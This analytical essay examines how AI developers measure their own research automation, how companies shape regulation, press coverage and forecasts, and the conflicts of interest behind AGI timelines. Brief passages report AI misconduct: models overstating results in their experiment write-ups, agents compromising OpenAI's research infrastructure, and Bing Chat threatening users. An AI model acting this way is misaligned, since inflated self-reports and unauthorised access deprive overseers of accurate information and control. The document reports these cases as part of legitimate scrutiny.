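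METR, an outside body, attempted the same measurement at Anthropic in an assessment published in November and summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This fits the company's August judgement better than it first appears to, because if the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied, say, 60% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double.

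METR's comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes, so outsiders can check the acceleration. They cannot check its cause in the same way, because that requires evidence from inside Anthropic, and the company redacted parts of the assessment. METR's result is compatible with Google's, since the two companies may have been moving at different speeds. Outsiders cannot be sure, because Anthropic was measured on a public index and Google on its own.

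### Who chooses the measure

A developer holds the data and usually also decides what to count. OpenAI counted tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and The Decoder reported that output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. That figure would also rise if researchers' agents wrote twice as much useless text. According to the same article, Anthropic put the human share of "directional decisions" at a single-digit percentage in early June. Readers could have concluded that Claude made more than nine in ten of the decisions in June but led only about a quarter of the work in August. Both figures can be correct, because deciding what to try next within a task is much less than leading a project, but they give very different impressions.

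Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reported that Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The result depends heavily on which points the company picked, because a mediocre model would score well if the researcher had gone wrong at many of them.

Developers also publish unflattering measures. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark built at Anthropic, asks models which of two AI safety research proposals is better and compares their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. The benchmark has only 92 pairs of proposals, so a few different answers would shift the score. Still, the result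 suggests that Anthropic's model was weak at judging which research is worth doing in the same month that the company had it leading 26% of the work.

In October, Epoch AI set a test that no developer designed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which checks whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published and the model had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, makes a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Models ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully match it.

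The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a warning for any company that relies on its models to rate their own contribution. On the main question, one method is a small sample, and it sets a high bar. Its inventors thought it successful enough to publish, and most human teams with the same budget might not have matched it either. A fairer test would give several teams of researchers the same starting point and count how many got as far. Epoch AI also has to find a new method whenever new models have learned the old one. Developers could run the test more easily, because they have unpublished methods that no model has been trained on.

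*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill, how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so that coding skill would not be mistaken for good judgement. The eight tasks, which the researchers keep secret so that models cannot learn them, included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the tasks under the same conditions. At least two experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard for it.

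If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a given result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the researchers also compared final results, regardless of computing time. By that measure, the models' performance relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. A model that reaches the expert's result in half the time and then stops improving does very well on the first measure but no better than the expert on the second.

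Choosing one trend over the other can move a forecast by more than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They called the substitution naive. It assumes that the trend will continue and that their tasks, which they designed to give quick feedback, resemble research at the leading companies. The trend in final results would have given them no reason to bring the date forward. Readers can see how much the choice matters because Jaffe and Sherburn published both trends, but when a developer picks one measure of its own progress, readers normally see only that one.

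Models have beaten experts when given a problem with quick feedback, but have done much worse at inventing a method or judging which research is worth doing. This fits what outsiders have seen inside the companies. A METR risk assessment of four leading developers, cited in *rTaste* (2026), found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The British government's AI Security Institute noted in its *Technical primer* of 30 November that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

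These tests and assessments give outsiders a reasonable picture of what AI can do in research. It is much harder for them to know how much faster research is going at each company, because each developer counts something different and nobody can convert one company's figure into another's. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves. If every developer reported against the same list of research tasks, outsiders could at least compare one company with another and one year with the next. The developers would still have to supply the figures, and neither California's law nor the EU's requires them to.

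## How governments, the press and investors come to rely on developers' forecasts

AI developers could earn trust as weather forecasters do, by making predictions that others check and remember, but few of the people who quote developers have done any such checking. Developers gained most of their standing by hiring researchers, accepting invitations to testify, taking reporters' calls and paying for conferences. These activities are not improper in themselves, but they have little to do with whether the forecasts are right. Unlike ordinary forecasters, developers can also gain trust by helping to make their predictions come true, because they build the technology they are forecasting.

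### Where the researchers and computers are

Anyone who wants to know where AI is heading will naturally ask the people who work on it, and much of the most advanced work now happens inside companies. Until about 2020, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, outsiders could get the code, models and methods behind most leading systems. Companies still publish a lot of research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. But companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, to the dismay of many researchers, never published a report on what had caused them.

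The gap between companies and universities is even wider in computing power. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post dated 6 September, that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices it charges outside customers. That comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, excluding the cost of experiments. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million a year. A professor whose grant supports two doctoral students cannot afford to work this way, and so cannot say from experience how much it speeds up research.

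Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the study of technology differs from most other sciences of global importance because the industry that might face regulation also generates and controls the data. Their argument covers social media, search engines and AI, but it fits social media best. Outsiders cannot rerun Facebook's news feed with different settings, whereas anyone can question a released AI model, and some developers let people download their models and examine their inner workings. In AI, the argument applies most strongly to unreleased models.

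### Hearings, donations and changes of job

In 2023 and 2024 a US Senate subcommittee held a series of hearings called Oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, lists the witnesses. Altman and an IBM executive testified at the first hearing, Amodei at the second, and Nvidia's chief scientist and Microsoft's president at the third. Academics testified alongside them, though Leach classes one of the best known, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, under both academia and the technology industry. Witnesses at the sixth hearing, on "insiders' perspectives", included critics such as Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. Having worked at a developer was a credential for some of the critics as well as for the executives.

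Companies also spend money on politics. Campaign Legal Center reported in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the November midterm elections. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The organisation campaigns against unlimited election spending and uses strong language about it. Donations can help to elect senators who already believe in a date for AGI, though they cannot create that belief.

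Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting officials to discuss some questions and not others, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Seven mentioned "cultural capture through status", the channel closest to deference, in which officials adopt an industry's views because they admire the people in it. Some people who work on AI policy think prestige has more influence than money, but 17 interviews aren't enough to test that, because they reflect which channels came readily to mind and not how strong each one is.

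Staff also move between companies and governments. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of such moves. The team listed 27 ways an industry can bend regulation, and two members read each of 100 news articles to look for them. They found ten cases of people moving between public office and private companies in conflicting roles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official still owned part of a company while in office.

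Those counts depend heavily on how the team chose its articles. It had collected 25 of them during months of discussion among experts who were worried about capture, and 24% of these reported such a move. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits, and only 5% of them did. The gap was wider for lobbying, at 40% against 3%. The readers also chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed their differences. Their work shows that such moves happen at a high level and in several countries, but it gives little idea of how often. A government that wants staff who have trained large models has few places to find them outside the companies.

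Developers helped draft the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues report that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a related worry that officials now rely on the companies' infrastructure and technical expertise to implement the rules.

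### Company sources in the press

Journalists relied on companies for AI news well before ChatGPT. An early survey, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that a third of articles drew on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as drew on government and nearly twice as many as drew on academics. Birhane and colleagues cite later counts with similar results. In one analysis of 1,000 articles, the 25 most-quoted people and organisations included nobody from civil society. In another, 67% of the New York Times's quotations on AI came from technology companies and 6% from civil society.

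Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a story about a new product has to quote the company that made it. Reporters' choice of labels is harder to excuse. The New York Times analysis found that they called industry insiders "experts" and people from civil society "sceptics", which encourages readers to trust the insiders before hearing either side.

Companies can also choose who hears from them first. In January 2026 Axios received Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* before its publication, and Axios's article called him the architect of "the most powerful and popular AI system for global business". It explained why his warning mattered by noting that Anthropic had built some of the world's most advanced models and that Silicon Valley was talking about its new coding tools. Those are good reasons to believe that Amodei can build AI, but the article did not mention how his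 earlier forecasts had turned out, and it quoted nobody else. It did include his caveat that continued exponential progress was "not certain" and his warning that AI companies are themselves a danger.

Early access gives the outlet a story before its rivals and gives the company a first account written before most critics have read the document. Long interviews work in a similar way. Heath's (2026) TIME profile, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, is based on extensive conversations with OpenAI's leaders about their vision for the company. Reporters learn things this way that they could not learn otherwise. But companies can also withhold access, and academics with well-argued doubts have no unreleased models to show reporters.

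### Research and conferences that companies pay for

In the neighbouring field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the research in top journals has ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these articles do not disclose them. A fairly small group of scientists with long-standing industry relationships accounts for the pattern. Many reviewers and editors also have undisclosed ties. Research with industry ties gets more attention from policymakers and the news, and tends to focus on topics other than the effects of a platform's large-scale features.

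That last finding is the most useful for thinking about AI. Even if every paper is accurate, officials who read the literature will come away with a lopsided picture if few of the papers examine the product's design. But the researchers found only an association, and companies may prefer to fund scientists who were already interested in other things.

Ties to industry are common in AI research as well. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 comparison of technology and tobacco companies, found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point taken funding or a job from a big technology company. Casper and colleagues, who cite this finding, also criticise a 2024 article that called for AI policy to rest on science and evidence. Five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others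 had co-founded AI start-ups. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. People in the field would have recognised some of the names, but a legislator's aide might have taken all 17 for disinterested academics.

Sponsorship does not always silence critics. Birhane and colleagues list FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, among the events that big technology companies sponsor, yet they published their criticism of those companies there.

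### Regulatory capture and information capture

Critics often call all of these routes "capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit (Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a rule matching an industry's wishes does not prove capture, since the regulator may agree with the industry because the industry is right. Showing capture requires evidence that the regulator would have decided differently without the industry's influence and that the public was worse off as a result.

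Information capture is a narrower concept, in which an industry gains influence over regulators by supplying the information they depend on. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who described it in 2010, was mostly concerned with companies submitting so much technical material that only other companies can keep up with it. AI developers could gain the same influence with very little material if they hold the few facts that matter and release them selectively. A regulator can be honest, hard-working and hostile to the industry and still understand the subject as the industry presents it.

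Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that even "capture" is too generous a word for the companies, because an industry can only capture a regulator that is independent to begin with. In his view, the AI companies originated the rules, so they have no need to capture anything. The calls for a slowdown that September give him some support, because the main proposals came from the heads of the companies. But a proposal can be good even if its author stands to gain from it, and Carney's argument is more about where the rules came from than whether they would work.

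### The evidence in 2,664 public comments

Researchers can test part of the regulatory capture argument using the public records of federal rule-making in the United States. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a public file called a docket, to which anyone may submit a comment. The agency must consider the comments before it issues a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, examined the evidence people had submitted to 40 dockets on AI at ten agencies.

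The dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers kept 2,664 after removing duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They used a language model to identify every source each comment cited, after checking its output against 107 comments they had labelled by hand. Then they sorted the commenters into six types and estimated how many sources each type would cite in a comment of the same typical length.

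| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | about 8 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | no significant difference |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited less than every other group in this table except individuals, so they do not appear to have been overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. They mostly cited websites and rarely cited research, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's frequent demand that AI policy follow the evidence.

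Tran and colleagues also counted self-citations, in which commenters cite their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters did this at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations, about 55 each, compared with little more than two each for everyone else. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. A few organisations do seem to build the evidence base out of their own work, and most of them are not companies.

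These results are evidence against Wagner's version of information capture, at least in this setting, but much weaker evidence against the idea that regulators depend on developers. The business category includes every company that commented, from chipmakers to hospitals' software suppliers, so the results are of little use for judging the handful of developers. Companies can also leave legal citations to their trade associations, which often speak for them and cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did.

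The researchers recorded who cited each source, but not who funded it or supplied its data. If a university cites a paper from a developer's laboratory, the developer's information reaches the agency under the university's name. The self-citation count may also miss some company material, because businesses cite mostly websites, and the records linking sources to organisations are less complete for websites than for research articles. A developer's citation of its own safety report, for example, usually points to a page on its own site.

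One would expect a commenter with epistemic authority to cite few sources, just as a famous surgeon can usually give an opinion without the citations a student would need. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own standing instead of outside sources. If an agency already takes OpenAI's word on what its models can do, OpenAI has no reason to cite sources for its claims. But counting citations cannot distinguish a company that relies on its reputation from one that has no evidence.

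The study also cannot show whether any of the comments changed a rule, since many of the dockets have not yet led to one. Earlier research on rule-making in general is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love, who analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited had led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups but rejected their requests. Companies that want to persuade officials about the future of AI may therefore do better with a hearing or a long article in Axios, which reaches more officials than a docket does.

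### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Oil companies and drug manufacturers can also gain authority in all of these ways. AI developers have another, because they control much of what they forecast. When a chief executive predicts that AI will do a researcher's job by a certain date, the company's plans are part of the reason to expect it, and the prediction can attract the money needed to carry out those plans.

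The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His best-known example was a financially sound bank that fails because a false rumour that it is about to fail makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. Merton reserved the term for beliefs that are false at first and become true because people act on them. A developer's forecast can have a similar effect without being false at first, if making it public changes the odds of the outcome.

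A simple model shows what this does to the idea of an accurate forecast. Let f be the probability of success that a developer announces, and let s(f) be the real probability of success once investors have heard the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

s(f) = f

In a simple example, investors will fund a project only if the developer gives it at least a 50% chance of success. The project has a 70% chance of succeeding with the money and a 20% chance without it. If the developer announces 70%, the investors fund the project and the forecast is correct. If it announces 20%, they don't, and that forecast is correct too. A forecast of 40% would be wrong, because the project would go unfunded and its real chance would be 20%. Technical knowledge can't determine which of the two accurate forecasts is the right one, so the developer chooses between them when it makes its announcement.

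A developer's record of successful forecasts may therefore partly reflect its skill at raising money. An outsider who had said 20% might have understood the technology just as well. The reason a forecast is accurate doesn't always matter. A school planning its courses for 2028 only needs to know what AI will be able to do by then. But a legislator deciding whether the project should go ahead could be badly misled by a forecast that sounds like a scientific finding but partly describes what the company intends to do and expects people to pay for.

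The News International reported that Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A company is unlikely to spend that much unless it expects AI to become far more useful. Once the data centres are running, researchers can use the extra chips to run more experiments and train larger models, which makes the expected improvement more likely.

It is impossible to say how much of that money followed from developers' forecasts, because investors can also look at sales. Campaign Legal Center put the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025, and by some measures it had passed $100 billion in 2026. An investor could have decided to put money into data centres on those figures alone.

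Developers also have limited control over whether their forecasts come true. They can buy computing power, but whether half of entry-level office jobs disappear depends on thousands of employers, and a forecast of disaster may prompt people to prevent it. The argument that forecasts fulfil themselves is strongest for predictions about a developer's own research, where the same people set the goal, do the work and announce the result.

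### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made predictions about automating its own research in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher", able to handle whole research projects by itself, by 2028. Altman called both goals "plausible" and gave March 2028 as the date for the second. He also described them as the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

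News outlets described OpenAI's broadcast differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* treated the dates as goals and put them in the same headline as a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. A reporter at The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction". Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI had announced what it meant to do, how likely it thought success was and how much computing it wanted.

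On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) said the post gave an unusually detailed picture of how far the automation had gone.

On that definition the claim is believable, and OpenAI deserves credit for naming a date nearly a year ahead and meeting it. But the definition leaves much of the work to humans. According to the same post, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI's figure of about three days of agent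 work for each human day measures how much work the company hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A human intern also needs supervision, so none of this rules out the word "intern", but it does mean that the target was loose enough for a range of systems to meet it.

The success is some evidence of foresight, but weaker evidence than an equally specific success by an outsider would be. OpenAI set the goal, made it the centre of its research, supplied the definition and measured the result, and nobody outside the company had a test that it could have failed.

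The announcement then spread quickly. Engadget reported it with the definition and attributed it to OpenAI, and Ammon News, a Jordanian site, reposted the article the next day as *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Constantin (2026) took the headline *‘We now have an AI research intern’* from Altman's own words at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September. The reporting was accurate, but all three articles relied on one source, so on Goldman's reckoning the repetition should not have increased the confidence of someone who read all three.

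OpenAI still holds to its 2028 goal and says it is making strong progress towards it. The company has also shown that it can slow itself down. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it tightened security around Astra, its most advanced class of model, and the number of chips assigned to that work fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other projects onto most of the idle chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

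That episode shows that OpenAI can choose to miss its own date, so the date is partly a prediction of its decisions about safety. But when OpenAI restricted one kind of work, its researchers soon found other uses for the computing power, which suggests that a company with so much invested in chips does not slow down easily. If OpenAI wanted outsiders to be able to judge its forecasting in March 2028, it could publish now the tasks that a "legitimate AI researcher" would have to complete, and let someone else run the test.

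### When nobody else has an answer

A simpler explanation for much of this deference is that officials are short of time and staff. An official who has to brief a committee by Friday needs some view of what AI will be able to do in two years, and often only the developers have one ready. Dickinson cites a legal scholar's observation that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to industry experts. On this account, officials would happily use an independent forecast if they had one.

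People can rely on a source they don't trust when they have no other estimate. Sacks fits this explanation well, because he suspected Altman's and Amodei's motives but had no rival estimate.

Universities and civil society organisations submitted more evidence to agency dockets than businesses did, which counts against the idea that agencies rely on developers. But agencies usually leave a docket open for weeks and ask how they should write a rule. They seldom ask how capable next year's models will be, and universities have much less to offer on that question. There are few alternatives to developers' forecasts because companies hired many of the people who might have supplied them and hold the data those people would need.

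The two explanations call for different remedies. Tighter limits on donations and job changes would not help an agency that has no other source of forecasts. If an agency's head owns shares in a developer, better forecasts would do little. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government, which would help with both problems.

Officials could also try to rely less on forecasts. Dickinson argues that because lawmakers cannot foresee how a technology will develop, they should mostly use general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which apply whatever happens. Casper and colleagues start from similar uncertainty but conclude nearly the opposite, that governments should quickly pass rules requiring companies to produce and share evidence. Neither approach depends on knowing when AGI will arrive. A duty to report serious incidents is useful whether AGI arrives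 in 2028 or 2040, so an official can support one without deciding whose timeline to believe.

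## Conflicts of interest and the direction in which they push

Even officials who have no other estimate need to know whether developers mean what they say. The second premise of the argument for deference is that developers say what they believe, and believe it because of what they know. But an executive may say something he doesn't believe, or he may believe it for reasons that have little to do with his laboratory's results. Most of the public argument since September has been about insincerity, but sincere, poorly grounded belief is probably more common and is much harder to detect.

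### Conflict of interest, bias, error and lying

A speaker has a conflict of interest when their gains could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not they do. A 2009 report on medical research by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, similarly defined it as a risk that a secondary interest, such as a fee, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. A judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict of interest before she hears any evidence, and still has one if she reaches the right verdict.

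Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and it can exist without any interest in the outcome. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy is biased. An error is a single wrong answer, which even an unbiased forecaster will sometimes give. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true.

Conflicts of interest, errors, bias and lies each take different evidence to establish. If a chief executive owns shares in her company, that is enough to show that she has a conflict of interest when she predicts AGI by 2028. Nobody can call the prediction an error until 2028 is over. Showing that she is biased would take a long run of her forecasts, and showing that she is lying would take evidence of what she says in private. Critics of the industry often establish only the conflict of interest but write as if they had established a lie.

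### Early dates, alarm and reassurance

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, a profit that arrives in 2028 is worth about three times as much to them as the same profit in 2040. Such a forecast also attracts researchers, who want to be present for the important work and usually receive part of their pay in shares. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". About two weeks later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Altman may have believed what he wrote, but a company with such a plan would also want its backers to believe it.

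Alarming forecasts can also serve a developer's interests. They suggest that the product is powerful and the company responsible, and they may lead to rules that a rich company can meet more easily than a small one. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by emphasising safety.

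Reassurance helps a company that wants to avoid regulation or sell more chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) gives the full remark, which was only about 2030, but Fortune's summary of the same article turned it into a 0% chance of AI doomsday in general. Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and thought that companies should put more engineering effort into them.

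Huang's claim is a clear forecast because it has a date and a probability, but it is almost useless as a test of his judgement. If the world survives 2030, someone who said 1% will look about as wise as Huang, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

Nvidia's interest is unusually simple, because it would sell fewer chips if the developers all slowed down. The developers' interests are more complicated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report that he backed out after heavy criticism. Two months later he and Altman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI should surpass people, with safeguards before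 each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted different things from different audiences. His shares in OpenAI gave him a conflict of interest in both cases.

Even when incentives are this mixed, statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Google DeepMind's finding that AI had not significantly accelerated its research is one example, since the opposite result would have made the company look better to investors. A warning from Nvidia would be another.

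### Four versions of the charge

Many commentators responded to the September warnings by accusing the companies of acting in their own interest. They made at least four different accusations, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

According to the hype version of the argument, talk of danger is advertising. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked whether the warnings were meant to attract more investment. She left the question open because she thought speculating about what the executives believe could waste a lot of time. The State of AI argued more firmly that warning about the technology while building it faster had been commercially useful to Anthropic, because it set the company apart from its rivals.

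Lennard herself argues that talk of extinction is a distraction that lets executives avoid the known harms of AI, whatever they believe. She adds that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Because her argument is about where attention goes, the executives' sincerity would not refute it. But it assumes that worry about extinction displaces worry about other harms. Talk of extinction might instead make the public more suspicious of AI in general, and the executives would then face more opposition to their data centres.

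The most popular version of the argument is regulatory capture, and people across the political spectrum make it. From the right, the columnist Erick Erickson pointed out in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which ran in The Alpena News and The Patriot Post, that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. He told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. The libertarian writer Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and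 make it less transparent.

Huang made a similar charge when he said the companies were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He did not claim to know why, but said the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". This is a poor inference from someone whose company would lose money if the warnings were right.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Collusion is not usually this public, but an agreement among competitors to restrict output can harm customers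 whatever its motive, and a court could find that such an agreement existed without deciding whether anyone exaggerated the danger.

Karpf makes the narrowest charge. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but objects that the three steps in the September essay "all benefit Anthropic", and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, so they would tend to preserve its lead. Amodei also wants governments to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

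The proposals probably would help Anthropic, but that is weak evidence about its motive, because a company that had adopted its testing practices out of genuine concern would also want its rivals to adopt them. Musk's support counts slightly against Karpf, because a company that is behind has little reason to preserve the current ranking. But Musk is less independent than he looks, because Ortutay's report lists his company SpaceX among the few large customers on which Anthropic relies for much of its revenue.

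Altman passes Karpf's other test, whether an executive will delay a share sale, even though Karpf thinks him less sincere than Amodei. Altman put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, citing safety. He may not have given up much by doing so. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed its papers confidentially in June and said then that it had not settled on a date.

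### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the critics in October. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) he calls all of the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

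Alexander supports the first premise with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, became prominent campaigners on the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

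The survey is good evidence that the worry did not originate in company press offices. It is weaker evidence about how widespread the worry is, because researchers chose whether to answer. If r is the share of the field that is worried, and a worried researcher is k times as likely to reply as an unworried one, the share of worried people among the replies will be

kr / (kr + 1 − r)

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, half the respondents would be worried even if only a third of the field were. A third would still be an alarming number of experts. The survey also doesn't support Alexander's comparison, "just as concerned", because it shows only that academics are worried and didn't put the same question to company staff. Nor did it ask about claims that companies made in 2026, such as Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months. A professor who gives extinction a 10% chance this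 century doesn't necessarily support an antitrust waiver.

Hinton's independence is also recent, since he worked at Google until 2023. That may make him a better witness, because he had seen a company from the inside and no longer had to please it, but it also makes him less separate from the industry.

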